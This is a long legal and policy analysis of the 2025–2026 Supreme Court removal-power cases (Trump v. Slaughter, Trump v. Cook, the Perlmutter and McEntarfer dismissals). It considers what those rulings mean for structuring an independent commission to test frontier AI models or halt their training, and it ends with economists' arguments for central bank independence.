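On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July, and it cut its earlier estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, within hours because of the report. He wrote on social media that the figures were rigged to make him and the Republicans look bad, but offered no evidence. White House officials defended the decision by pointing to the size of the revisions. But the bureau routinely revises its monthly figures because many employers answer its survey late, and the commissioner does not compile the figures. William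 Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same job in his first term, called the dismissal groundless.

McEntarfer had almost no legal grounds to challenge her dismissal. Her statute gave her a four-year term "unless sooner removed" and listed no causes for removal, so the President could dismiss her over a single report. Senate confirmation did make it harder to replace her. The Senate never voted on Trump's first choice, the economist E.J. Antoni, and the White House withdrew his name about two months later.

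Perlmutter's case is less clear. She runs the Copyright Office, a part of the Library of Congress that registers copyrights and advises Congress on copyright law. On 9 May 2025 the office released a pre-publication version of a report on the use of copyrighted works to train generative AI. The report suggested that technology companies would probably have to pay for licenses for some of this use. The next day the White House emailed her that her position was "terminated effective immediately", without giving a reason.

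Perlmutter says that Trump dismissed her because he disliked the report, and the timing supports her. But he had dismissed her superior, the Librarian of Congress Carla Hayden, two days earlier, before the report came out, and he then tried to install Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general and one of his former personal lawyers, as acting librarian. A President taking over the whole library might have removed the head of its copyright office anyway. Fritze (2026), in *Library of Congress official Trump tried to fire can keep her job*, reports that Perlmutter's own lawsuit says only that Trump "allegedly disagreed" with the findings. The administration has mostly argued about its authority. In the *Application to Stay the Interlocutory Injunction* (2025), the Solicitor General, who represents the government before the Supreme Court, called the register an executive officer whom the President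 may remove. If he is right, her dismissal was lawful whatever the motive, and courts may never need to establish the motive.

No statute lists the grounds for dismissing a register, so Perlmutter's case depends on who may dismiss her, a decision that federal law gives to the Librarian of Congress. A district judge refused to keep her in office during the lawsuit, but in September 2025 a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled that she could stay. Judge Florence Pan, joined by Judge Michelle Childs, found that only a Senate-confirmed librarian could dismiss the register and that Blanche's appointment was probably unlawful. CBS News' *Supreme Court says nation's top copyright official can keep job for now* reports that Pan compared the dismissal to a President trying to fire a federal judge's law clerk.

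The Supreme Court deferred the government's request for a stay in November 2025 and refused it on 30 June 2026, the day after it decided *Slaughter*, saying the refusal was "not a ruling on the merits". The copyright chief's appeal is still before the D.C. Circuit. In September 2026 she argued that the *Cook* ruling undercuts the district judge's reason for refusing to protect her (Moreno 2026, *Copyright Chief Says Cook Ruling Bolsters Firing Challenge*). The administration answered on 1 October that *Cook* gives her no right to remain in office during the appeal (Lidgett 2026, *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*).

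The outcome could also affect the AI report, which her office had not formally published by the summer of 2026. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler expects that if she stays, a final version could follow, which would help copyright owners suing AI developers.

Congress could try to shelter an AI testing office in the same way, by placing it in the legislative branch under a head whom only another legislative official could dismiss. Such an office could examine models and publish its findings, but it could not order a company to stop, because Congress may not give its own officers the power to carry out the law.

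## Trump v. Slaughter and what it means for an AI commission

When President Trump returned to office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democratic members and two Republicans. He named a new chair to replace Lina Khan, who resigned a few weeks later, as former chairs customarily do, leaving two members from each party. In March, Trump dismissed both remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, although his nominee for Khan's seat was already before the Senate and could soon have given Republicans a majority without any dismissals. Both sued, but Bedoya later resigned, which ended his case. Slaughter, whom Trump had first nominated in 2018, continued hers.

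On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts held that the clause protecting FTC commissioners from removal violates the separation of powers, because the commission carries out federal law and the President must be able to dismiss anyone who does so for him. Justices Alito, Gorsuch, Kavanaugh and Barrett joined the whole opinion. Justice Thomas joined all of it except the two pages in which Roberts listed questions he was leaving open. Justice Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson.

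### From one President to at-will removal

The Constitution gives the executive power to "a President" and requires him to take care that the laws are faithfully executed. It mentions removal from office only in connection with impeachment. Roberts inferred the President's removal power from the Constitution's structure. In the 1780s, most state governors could act only with the consent of a council. The drafters of the Constitution thought this had made governments weak, so they chose a single President. Alexander Hamilton defended the choice by arguing that when several people share executive power, each can blame the others and voters cannot tell who is at fault. A President needs officers to help him, but they use his power. If he could not dismiss them, people outside his control would hold part of the executive power, and the choice of a single President would mean little.

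Roberts's main historical evidence is a debate in the First Congress, known as the Decision of 1789. Congress was creating a Department of Foreign Affairs and had to decide who could dismiss its head. Some members thought the Senate must consent, since it had consented to the appointment. Others thought Congress could assign the power as it chose. James Madison led a group that believed the Constitution already gave the power to the President. The draft bill described the Secretary as "removable by the President", and Madison's allies persuaded the House to delete those words because they implied that Congress was granting the power. The replacement clause assumed that the President could remove the Secretary and specified who would then keep the department's records. Congress used the same approach for the War and Treasury Departments.

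Sotomayor accepts that this settled whether the President needs the Senate's consent to dismiss someone. She denies that it settled whether Congress may limit his reasons for doing so, because no version of the bill dealt with that. She says nearly every scholar who has studied the debate agrees, including some who broadly share the majority's view of the presidency. Roberts replied that the two questions are the same. If the power to dismiss comes from the Constitution, he wrote, Congress can no more restrict it than it can restrict the pardon power.

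Roberts's reply depends on the removal power being as absolute as the pardon power. Sotomayor pointed out that the President's power to appoint is not absolute, since Congress creates the offices and the Senate must approve his choices for senior ones. But those limits are written into the Constitution, which contains no explicit limit on dismissal. The Constitution has so little text on removal that both sides have to rely on what early politicians did. A few of the dissent's examples are awkward for the majority. One is the Sinking Fund Commission, which Congress created in 1790 to manage the national debt. Its five members included the Chief Justice and the Vice President, neither of whom a President could dismiss from his main job. Roberts answered that a President could still have removed them from the commission. Sotomayor found no evidence that any President ever did, and noted that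 he could not have replaced them.

Whoever is right about 1789, the majority's reliance on it prevents Congress from protecting the members of an AI commission by modeling the commission on the FTC of 1935. The government had argued that today's FTC is far more powerful than the one the Court protected that year, and a ruling on that ground alone would have left Congress this option. Roberts went further and endorsed the view that even the 1935 commission held executive power.

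### Why reliance and reasonableness failed as limits

Before overruling a precedent, the Court usually considers how well it was reasoned, how well it fits with other cases, how easily judges can apply it, and how much people have relied on it. Roberts found that all four factors counted against *Humphrey's Executor*. As evidence that it was hard to apply, he pointed to disagreement among lower-court judges about which agencies it protected. Sotomayor blamed most of the recent confusion on the Court's own emergency orders.

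The strongest argument for keeping the 1935 precedent was that Congress had built much of the government on it. Sotomayor notes, for example, that within weeks of the ruling the House amended the bill creating the National Labor Relations Board to give its members the same protection from removal. Roberts called such reliance "precisely the problem". In his view, Congress had used the decision to take power from the President, and a branch cannot acquire power simply by holding it for a long time.

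He also doubted that shielding a commission from the President frees it from politics. He quoted a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now one of the dissenters, who wrote that this insulation tends to strengthen Congress's hold over an agency. The same could happen to an AI commission. Members whom the President could not dismiss might still have to ask Congress for money every year, and AI companies can lobby a congressional committee as easily as they can lobby the White House.

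In a footnote, Roberts said that Congress's wish for independence could matter only when a court decides how much of a statute survives after striking down its removal protection. He wrote that if the dissenters believe Congress would generally have preferred no agency to one whose members the President can dismiss, they may argue so in a case that raises the question. An AI company under a halt order would have good reason to raise it, since the court might then strike down the halt power along with the protection. Going by the earlier cases, the company would probably lose unless the statute expressly tied the two together.

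As a fallback, Slaughter proposed that courts should uphold a limit on removal whenever Congress had reasonably decided that an office needed one. Roberts thought this test would not limit Congress at all, because Congress could then shield the Environmental Protection Agency, the Commerce Department or most of the Justice Department from the President. He saw no reason it would have to leave the President any say in dismissals. Sotomayor answered that Congress had held this freedom for ninety years and had never used it that way, and that courts could still strike down a limit that kept the President from his own duties, such as those in war or foreign affairs.

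The usual arguments for an independent halt body are that the danger is unusual, that officials would face intense pressure and that a mistake might be irreversible. Even if all of this is true, it would not help in court now that the reasonableness test has been rejected. Under *Slaughter*, judges ask what kind of power the official holds, not whether Congress had good reasons to protect her from removal.

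### What the Court counts as executive power

Roberts declined to define executive power. He said the FTC fell well inside it and pointed to three things the commission does.

The FTC writes binding rules. Congress banned "unfair or deceptive" practices in general terms, and the FTC decides which practices qualify. It also decides which documents companies must hand over before a merger and how websites must obtain a parent's consent before collecting a child's data. Roberts treated filling out a statute in this way as an executive power, even though the resulting rules look like laws.

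The FTC also investigates businesses and judges the resulting cases itself. Roberts stressed that it can require a company to obey its orders, under threat of financial penalties, before the case reaches a court.

Finally, the FTC sues on behalf of the United States and chooses whether to seek an injunction, a penalty or refunds for customers. In 2025 it secured a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon. Roberts said the choice of whether to sue lies at the very core of executive authority.

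He did not say whether any one of the three would be enough, but elsewhere in the opinion he wrote that an agency exercises executive power whenever it executes a law against private parties, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". He also wrote that the Court had long ago given up the idea that a power can be only partly executive. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the President can now probably remove members of dozens of commissions at will.

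The two pages that Thomas refused to join set out what the majority did not decide. Roberts wrote that some bodies Congress creates hold no executive power, such as Georgetown University, the Boy Scouts and a society of florists, all of which have congressional charters. More usefully, he cited *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), a campaign-finance case in which the Court separated the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which can count as help for Congress. He also left room for functions that people outside the executive branch have traditionally performed, such as those of the Federal Reserve. He set aside courts that Congress created outside the ordinary judiciary, such as the Tax Court and the Court of Federal Claims, because nobody had argued about them in this case.

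Roberts did not say whether Congress may still protect inferior officers. At most, they fall under his general remark that the ruling does not determine "the fate of officials not before us."

Five justices signed these reservations. If a case about a commission that only tested AI models came before the same nine justices, the three dissenters would probably vote to uphold its members' protection from removal, and two more votes would make a majority.

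### An AI commission taken function by function

Suppose Congress creates a five-member AI commission whose members serve staggered seven-year terms and can be dismissed only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission tests frontier models and publishes its findings. It sets by rule a capability threshold, such as a level of skill at designing pathogens, above which companies need permission to continue training. It can order a company to stop, fine it for disobeying, and sue. *Slaughter* decided only the position of FTC commissioners, so every answer in the table is an inference. Each row assumes that the commission has only the function listed.

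| Function | Closest point in *Slaughter* | Would for-cause protection survive? | How firm the inference is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models that companies submit voluntarily | Investigative and informative powers under *Buckley* | Probably | Moderate |
| Testing models that companies must hand over | FTC investigations of businesses | Uncertain | Weak |
| Publishing findings | Informative powers under *Buckley* | Probably | Moderate |
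| Setting a capability threshold by rule | FTC's binding rules | Almost certainly not | Strong |
| Ordering a company to stop | FTC's in-house orders | Almost certainly not | Strong |
| Fining a company | In-house orders backed by penalties | Almost certainly not | Strong |
| Suing a company | FTC's civil suits | No | Very strong |

Testing is the hardest of these to classify. *Buckley* suggests that a body that gathers information for Congress holds no executive power. But Roberts called investigative powers "quintessentially executive" when he criticized the 1935 ruling for relabeling them. The difference is probably whether the investigation serves to enforce the law. A commission that examined models with the companies' agreement and reported to Congress would resemble the body *Buckley* describes. One that could demand a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how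 it behaves) to check for violations would look more like the FTC.

Another reason for caution is that *Buckley* concerned who may appoint officials, and the Court has not yet used it to uphold a limit on dismissing them. Sotomayor evidently doubts that investigators are safe from the ruling, since her list of agencies it may transform includes the Chemical Safety Board, which she describes as investigating chemical disasters.

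Publishing findings raises fewer difficulties if they have no legal effect. A developer might lose customers over a report that its model can help to build a weapon, but the report would not require anyone to act. If the statute required the Secretary of Commerce to halt any model that the commission found dangerous, the commission would in effect decide which models to halt, and a court would have good reason to say that the commissioners were executing the law. The commission's independence would be safest if the Secretary were free to ignore its findings, but it would also achieve the least in that case.

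A capability threshold is the kind of rule Roberts described. Congress would supply a phrase such as "unacceptable risk", and the commission would define it in terms that bind every developer. The commissioners could keep their removal protection by recommending a threshold and leaving Congress to enact it, but Congress might take years, and the threshold could be obsolete before the vote.

An order to stop is, if anything, easier to classify as executive than what the FTC does, because it applies a statute to one named company and takes effect before any court has reviewed it. Requiring the commission to ask a judge for the order would not preserve the members' removal protection either, because the decision to go to court is also executive. It would, though, leave the final decision to a judge, whom no President can dismiss.

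The same five commissioners would perform most of these functions, and an official cannot be removable at will as a rulemaker and protected as a tester. Roberts wrote that all that remained of the 1935 ruling was its observation about agencies that exercise "no part of the executive power". Under that wording, the power to fine would be enough to end the commissioners' protection, so the commission described here would almost certainly lose its for-cause clause. The President could then dismiss all five members for publishing an unwelcome test result. Separating the testers from the officials who issue orders would give the testers a better chance of keeping their protection.

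The commission could not easily rely on the historical exception. The majority connects the Federal Reserve to the national banks of 1791 and 1816, which Presidents did not fully control, and AI regulation has no precedent that old.

### Hearing officers, engineers and other agencies

Commissioners would rely on a chief scientist, hearing officers who judge disputes with companies, and engineers who run the tests. It is now unclear whether Congress can protect these people from dismissal. In *United States v. Perkins* (1886), the Court allowed Congress to protect inferior officers appointed by a department head. This was one of two recognized exceptions to the President's removal power, and the majority in *Slaughter* eliminated the other in June. Sotomayor thought the majority's logic also applied to lower-ranking officials, because a protected subordinate breaks the chain of command just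 as a protected commissioner does. At oral argument, the government's lawyer did not deny that the logic extends to inferior officers. The Congressional Research Service also asks whether the President could now dismiss an inferior officer directly, even when the law gives someone else the power to appoint that officer.

Erwin Chemerinsky, dean of Berkeley's law school and a critic of the ruling, expects courts to uphold removal protections for magistrate and bankruptcy judges because they assist federal district courts and hold no executive power (*A President Unbound*, 2026). He finds it harder to predict what will happen to administrative law judges, who hear cases inside agencies. For ordinary civil servants, he thinks the Court might distinguish between officers and employees. If it did, an engineer who tests a model would be better protected from removal than the official who signs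 the report.

The government had begun challenging removal protections for lower-ranking officials before *Slaughter*. Bloomberg Government's *Agency Judges' Job Protections Take Hit in Boost for Trump Power* reports that the Merit Systems Protection Board, then down to two Republican members, ruled that civil service protections for immigration judges impeded the President's authority over the executive branch. The board reasoned that these judges use independent judgment and that their decisions become final if nobody appeals. A lawyer quoted in the article expected the ruling to apply to all administrative law judges. The immigration judges appealed to the Federal Circuit, which reviews the board's decisions. Hearing officers at an AI commission would be vulnerable to the same reasoning if their rulings on a halt became final whenever a company did not appeal.

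*What the Supreme Court's Slaughter Decision Means for the NLRB*, from the law firm Proskauer, argues that the reasoning in *Slaughter* strongly suggests courts would also strike down the labor board's removal clause. The D.C. Circuit had already done so in December 2025, as National Law Review reported, and the Supreme Court has since left that ruling in place.

On 30 June the Court refused to let the administration remove the Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, during her lawsuit, which left a different question for the D.C. Circuit. The law firm Gibson Dunn suggests in *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) that Roberts's reservation about functions outside the executive branch may cover agencies in the legislative branch. If so, an AI testing office could be safer in the legislative branch than in a commission. But Roberts did not name such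 agencies, and the Copyright Office also applies a federal statute to private parties when it decides whose works to register.

### How much power to give a body the President controls

Sotomayor would have left the choice to Congress and the President together. She began with a list of functions, including some involving nuclear energy and chemical hazards, that both had agreed to keep at some distance from party politics. Under her approach, Congress could give the hypothetical AI commission all of its functions and protect its members from removal, unless that protection kept the President from doing his constitutional job. A President might still have some success invoking that exception by arguing that decisions about frontier AI now affect defense and relations with China.

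She also wrote that if Congress had given the FTC too much power over the years, the Court could have taken away the excess and left the commissioners protected. For an AI commission, Roberts's approach would preserve the power to stop a company but give the President control of the people who use it. Sotomayor's alternative would keep the commission independent but might leave it with little power beyond testing models and reporting on them.

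Gorsuch agreed with the majority about removal but was uneasy about the result. Writing only for himself, he observed that the commissions keep all the authority Congress gave them, and that the President now controls it. Agencies can still judge cases in-house, he wrote, "but now the house is white". He imagined a company out of favor with the White House that might survive an investigation by the communications regulator, but then face an FTC rule banning one of its practices and prosecution for a new crime announced by the SEC. An AI halt order would be a powerful addition to that list, because it could stop a company's main business in a day.

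He also warned that Congress would struggle to take such powers back. It can delegate authority by a simple majority, but a President who wants to keep that authority can veto the repeal, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses. If Congress gave an independent commission the power to halt frontier AI and a court then removed the commission's independence, Congress might lack the votes to withdraw the power.

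Gorsuch's solution is for the courts to narrow agencies' powers, and most of the doctrines he lists would affect an AI statute. The nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from handing its lawmaking power to anyone else. A law that let a commission ban any "unsafe" model would be open to that challenge, whereas the FRONTIER Act includes figures for deaths and property damage that a judge could measure an order against. The major questions doctrine requires clear statutory authority for extraordinary powers, so an existing agency that tried to halt a training run under a general consumer-protection law would probably fail that test. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Court ruled that the right to a jury prevented the SEC from imposing penalties for securities fraud through its own judges, so a commission that fined AI companies in-house could expect a similar lawsuit.

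These limits would make it harder for a President to abuse a halt power. They would also make the power less useful against dangers Congress had not foreseen, a serious drawback when the technology changes in months. Gorsuch acknowledges that the Court has sometimes been reluctant to enforce the nondelegation rule, and no other justice joined his concurrence. Drafters can use his opinion to anticipate where challenges will come from, but it is a poor guide to how many would succeed.

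### Whom voters can blame for a halt

The majority's practical argument is about accountability. When officials use power badly, Roberts wrote, people should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire." If five protected commissioners share a decision, voters can remove none of them, and the President can say it was not his doing. Roberts quoted Charles Pinckney, a delegate to the 1787 convention, who feared that an able council would thwart a President and that a weak one would shield him from blame.

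The worry that removal protections let officials avoid blame applies well to AI. If a protected commission voted three to two against halting a model that then helped someone carry out an attack, the President could blame the commission, and the two dissenting members could blame the other three. After *Slaughter*, the President could not claim that he was powerless, because he could have replaced the members who refused to act.

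Critics reply that accountability to the President is one value among several. Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, conceded that electoral accountability "cannot be the only thing." Sotomayor says that Congress had balanced accountability with continuity in government and the impartial treatment of individual cases. She adds that Presidents already had plenty of influence over the FTC. They chose its chair, shaped its budget and could dismiss a commissioner for neglecting her duties, and the commission's priorities changed from one administration to the next.

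Chemerinsky objects that the argument assumes commissioners use the President's power, whereas he reads Sotomayor as saying that they use authority belonging to Congress. This objection is stronger for a body that writes rules than for one that issues halts. Congress may decide what conduct is illegal, but it could not use its own officers to order a particular company to stop because the company has broken the law.

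A stronger objection, at least for a halt power, is that elections come too late and cover too many issues. Voters judge a President on prices, wars and much else, and few would change their vote over a single order to an AI company. If he blocks a justified halt and nothing goes wrong, they may never learn that he took the risk. If something does go wrong, they can punish him only after the disaster the halt was supposed to prevent, and a second-term President cannot run again.

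Gibson Dunn also expects agency policy to swing more sharply from one President to the next, now that each can replace the leaders of formerly independent commissions. A company that received a 90-day halt order near the end of a presidency might do best to wait for a new President who would let the order lapse.

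## Trump v. Cook and the exception for the Federal Reserve

On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court issued *Trump v. Cook* and *Slaughter*, both written by Chief Justice Roberts. In *Cook*, five justices refused to let President Trump remove Lisa Cook from the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors while her lawsuit continued, and they held that Congress may protect the governors from at-will removal. A week later, the Congressional Research Service described *Cook* as the only exception so far to the *Slaughter* rule. An AI commission with both a halt power and members protected from at-will removal would have to fit within that exception.

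### Two mortgages and a letter

Cook, an economist, joined the board in 2022, and the Senate confirmed her in 2023 for a full term ending in 2038. On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, posted a letter on social media accusing her of mortgage fraud. As Justice Thomas summarizes the accusation, she took out a $203,000 mortgage on a Michigan property in June 2021 and a $540,000 mortgage on a Georgia property 14 days later, each time stating that the property would be her main home for the next year. Lenders often charge less for a main home, so a false statement can be a crime. Both loans predate her time in office. She denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors had not charged her when the justices ruled, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects Trump's attempt to fire Fed's Lisa Cook*.

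Less than 30 minutes after Pulte's post, Trump wrote that Cook had to resign. On 25 August he sent her a letter removing her immediately, saying that she might have made false statements and that he could no longer trust her integrity. No President had dismissed a governor in the central bank's 111 years. Unlike in most of the other lawsuits of 2025, the administration claimed to have legal cause instead of challenging the protection itself, so the judges had to decide what counts as cause.

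Cook sued three days later. On 9 September Judge Jia Cobb issued a preliminary injunction that kept Cook in office while the case went on. Cobb reasoned that only conduct in office could be cause for removal and that the Constitution entitled Cook to a hearing first. The D.C. Circuit left the order in place by two votes to one, and the Supreme Court let Cook keep working during the nine months it spent on the case.

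### What counts as cause

The Federal Reserve's statute lets the President remove a governor "for cause" but does not define the term. The government argued that courts may not review the President's judgment that he has cause, but conceded that they could intervene if he gave no cause at all. Roberts replied that judges cannot tell whether he has given cause without deciding what the word means, so courts may review the decision.

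The government argued that any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence counted as cause, as long as it was more than a policy disagreement. Cook wanted to limit cause to the grounds that other statutes recognized in 1935, which were inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance and ineligibility for the office. Roberts rejected both definitions and called for a "substantial threshold" that depends, at least in part, on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. Judges should ask whether the stated cause shows that the person is unfit for the post or whether the President just wants a more agreeable replacement.

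Roberts's reason closely resembles the one Sutherland gave in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935. If any misstep could serve as a pretext for dismissal, a governor would know this, and it would affect how she voted. Roberts accepted this argument for the Federal Reserve on the same day that he overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

The justices did not decide whether the mortgage allegation meets the threshold, and the court record did not contain the mortgage documents. The loans were private and older than Cook's appointment, which weakens their link to her duties. Justice Thomas, however, thought the same conduct would justify dismissing a bank's loan officer, and even more so someone who regulates banks. Justice Alito read the majority as rejecting Judge Cobb's rule that only conduct in office counts. If he is right, a President may search an official's past for grounds to remove them.

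Suppose Congress could validly protect the head of an AI testing office from removal except "for cause". Secretly owning shares in a company whose model she was testing would be serious and closely tied to her work, while a false statement on an old loan application would be harder to connect with it. But Roberts based the high threshold on the Federal Reserve's "unique historical status and role", so a court might read "for cause" as weaker protection in a statute about AI. Thomas noted that the Court in *Collins* had already described a bare "for cause" clause as weaker than the usual list of inefficiency, neglect and malfeasance, so Congress would protect her better by listing those grounds.

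### Notice, a hearing and a seat in the meantime

Roberts decided the case on procedure. He relied on *Reagan v. United States* (1901), where the Court wrote that "notice and hearing are essential" before removing an officer with a fixed term. The Court repeated the sentence two years later in *Shurtleff*, the customs appraiser's case. Roberts presumed that Congress had adopted this rule when it gave governors fixed terms and for-cause protection in 1913. A fixed term alone does not trigger the rule, because it only caps the tenure of an official whom the President can dismiss at will.

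Roberts asked only that the official receive an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. The hearing can take place entirely in writing, as long as it comes before the President's final decision. A social media post demanding Cook's resignation, with a link to a news article, did not qualify. Roberts's standard requires much less than President William Howard Taft did when he convened a formal committee of inquiry to decide whether he had cause to dismiss two members of a customs board.

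Thomas dismissed the 1901 sentence as an aside, since both officers in those cases lost without getting a hearing. He added that when Congress wants a hearing it usually says so, as it did for the labor board a month before it restored the Federal Reserve's for-cause clause in 1935. His point about drafting is a good one, so a careful drafter would not rely on *Cook* to supply the procedure. But even explicit wording may not be enough. Gwynne Wilcox had a statutory right to notice and a hearing, and she still lost her seat on the labor board once judges found the board's removal protection unconstitutional.

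The majority also held that a court may keep a governor in office during her lawsuit. The government argued that judges could at most award back pay. Roberts answered that courts of equity historically could not make the final decision on who held an office, but they could protect the person occupying it until another court decided. Thomas objected that the justices had never upheld an injunction against a President's removal of an executive officer in the Constitution's 237 years.

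In *Wilcox* the majority weighed the harm to the President against the harm to the official. Roberts did not weigh those harms in *Cook* because he stopped once he found the government unlikely to win. Justice Jackson would have weighed them and ruled for Cook on that basis alone. She reasoned that if the law forbids the dismissal, a President loses nothing by having to keep the official during the litigation.

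By mid-November 2026 Cook had worked under the injunction for more than 14 months, which is long enough for a member of a body regulating frontier AI to vote on four renewals of a 90-day halt order. Wilcox had spent most of her lawsuit out of office.

### The second attempt to dismiss Cook

The ruling left Trump free to try again to remove Cook after giving her a proper hearing. *Supreme Court Rules Trump Cannot Remove Lisa Cook From Fed* (Coen, 2026) reports that Trump promised "appropriate action immediately". On 20 July both sides asked the D.C. Circuit to return the case to the district court, according to Raw Story's *Trump abandons appeal after Supreme Court smackdown* (2026).

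In a memorandum dated 7 October, Trump set up a committee to investigate the allegations and tell him whether he has cause to remove Cook. The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed’s Cook with fresh White House inquiry* describes a plan for a closed four-hour hearing at the White House on 5 November, two days after the congressional elections. Cook's lawyers at first welcomed the chance to clear her name. By 17 November the administration had moved the hearing to 14 December, and Cook had refused to attend unless it changed the procedure, as Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026) recounts. Her lawyers called the process unfair and the outcome predetermined, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026).

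A four-hour hearing after weeks of notice is probably more than the minimum Roberts described. He did not require a neutral panel, and the President makes the final decision. Cook's refusal is therefore risky, because the government can argue that she turned down her chance to be heard. She may be better protected by the court review that follows, when a judge can ask whether the mortgage allegation is a pretext.

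She has some evidence that it is. Trump accuses the central bank of refusing to cut interest rates for political reasons, and in September its rate-setting committee raised them, even though his choice, Kevin Warsh, now leads it. The Straits Times quotes Krishna Guha, an analyst at the investment bank Evercore ISI, who thinks Trump blames a hostile board for constraining Warsh. Cook has always voted with the majority, and her removal would open a seat for Trump to fill.

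### The banks of 1791 and 1816

The government had not challenged the governors' removal protection, so the Supreme Court did not have to decide whether it was constitutional. Roberts addressed the question to answer Thomas, and said he did not want to create doubt about one of the world's most important financial institutions.

Roberts argued from history that the Federal Reserve belongs to a line of institutions reflecting the principle that politicians should not interfere with monetary policy. During the Revolutionary War, Congress printed so much money that the currency became almost worthless. It responded by chartering a bank that answered to private stockholders. The First Bank of the United States followed the same plan in 1791. Alexander Hamilton, who proposed it, feared that if the government ran the bank, people would suspect political manipulation and stop trusting its credit.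 The Second Bank, chartered in 1816, had 25 directors, of whom the President appointed only five. President Andrew Jackson vetoed its renewal in 1832. After decades of financial panics, Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913.

Thomas replied that the early banks were corporations with no government power. They did not officially set monetary policy, regulate other banks or act as their lender of last resort. The Board of Governors can write binding rules, fine a bank $1 million a day for reporting violations and ban individuals from the industry. He added that the Federal Reserve's designers admired the German Reichsbank and looked down on the American tradition. Roberts admitted that the Federal Reserve is more powerful than its predecessors but saw no reason to limit central banking to its 18th-century form.

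Justice Barrett also thought that the majority had understated the differences, and she cited law review articles by Aditya Bamzai and Aaron Nielson (2024) and by Lev Menand (2026). Her sharpest question was how history could support both the broad rule in *Slaughter*, in which she had joined Roberts that same day, and an exception to it. She also asked whether all of the Federal Reserve's present powers relate to monetary policy, and whether history might allow other exceptions. Roberts left both questions open.

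Justice Kavanaugh's concurrence gives a more practical reason for the exception, warning that even temporary doubt about the governors' tenure could cause turmoil in the world economy. That is a serious reason to protect them, but the majority in *Slaughter* had decided that good reasons alone do not allow Congress to protect officials from removal.

Only Roberts and Kavanaugh joined the majority opinions in both *Slaughter* and *Cook*. The other three votes in the *Cook* majority came from the justices who had dissented in *Slaughter*. If those three supported extending the exception to an AI body, they would need two more votes, so they would need both Roberts and Kavanaugh or at least one of the four justices who dissented in *Cook*. Of those four, only Thomas has said that the governors' protection is unconstitutional.

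### Whether an AI body could use the exception

The Congressional Research Service expects that the justices may look for founding-era institutions similar to an agency whose members claim protection from removal. No founding-era institution regulated software, so lawyers for an AI commission would have to argue from a general principle, as Roberts did. Hamilton's reasoning suits them fairly well. He wanted bank directors who could resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies", and an official deciding whether to halt a popular AI model would face similar temptations. But a principle that broad would also cover drug safety, air pollution and most other regulation, so it would bring back the test that the Court rejected in *Slaughter*. The comparison with the bank is also weak because refusing to lend to a company is a much smaller power than ordering it to stop work.

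Congress could also copy the Federal Reserve's structure. Commercial banks own the Fed's 12 regional banks, whose representatives help to set interest rates, and the majority in *Wilcox* called the Fed "quasi-private". AI developers could likewise own regional testing institutes under a national board. That would probably fail too, because Roberts relied on the Fed's structure together with the history, which a new institution would lack. Congress set up the accounting oversight board as a private nonprofit corporation, yet the Court struck down its members' protection in *Free Enterprise Fund*. Copying the Fed would also give AI companies a stake in the body that decides whether to halt them. A purely private association could bind its members by contract to obey a halt, and no President could dismiss its directors, but developers could refuse to join.

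The most direct approach would be to give the halt power to the Federal Reserve, whose governors are already protected from removal. Roberts anticipated something like this in a footnote. He upheld the institution with its existing enforcement powers but declined to suggest that Congress could add regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". A supporter could answer that AI affects employment and prices, which the Federal Reserve must consider. But energy policy affects them too, and stopping a model because it could help someone build a biological weapon has no real connection with interest rates. The board might be able to use its present supervisory powers to restrict a bank's use of a dangerous model. The developer could lose some customers as a result, but the restriction would not stop a training run.

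If Congress gave the Fed the power to halt AI models anyway, the first company to receive a halt order could argue that officials with that power cannot be protected from removal. The Court's usual remedy, which removes the officials' protection and keeps their powers, would let the President dismiss the people who set interest rates, so the justices would more likely strike down the AI power and keep the protection. Central bankers would have good reason to refuse the assignment, since a legal fight over an AI model could reopen Barrett's question about which of their existing powers are safe.

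## Central banks as a model, and the evidence on independence

Congress probably cannot extend the Federal Reserve's constitutional protection to an AI commission, but central banks remain the best-studied case of politicians agreeing not to overrule officials they appoint. Economists have a precise explanation of why a government might want this, and part of it applies to halting an AI model. Since the late 1970s they have tested whether independence works, with mixed results.

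### Promises that a government will want to break

The argument for central bank independence begins with Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). Their simplest example is a flood plain. The government would rather nobody built houses there, so it announces that it will build no levees. But once houses are there, protecting them is worth the cost, and the government builds the levees after all. People foresee this and build the houses.

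Inflation works in a similar way. Workers and firms agree on wages based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, firms hire more people, so a government that has promised stable prices gains by breaking its promise once wages are set. People foresee that too and ask for higher wages from the start. The country ends up with high inflation and no less unemployment than it would have had with stable prices.

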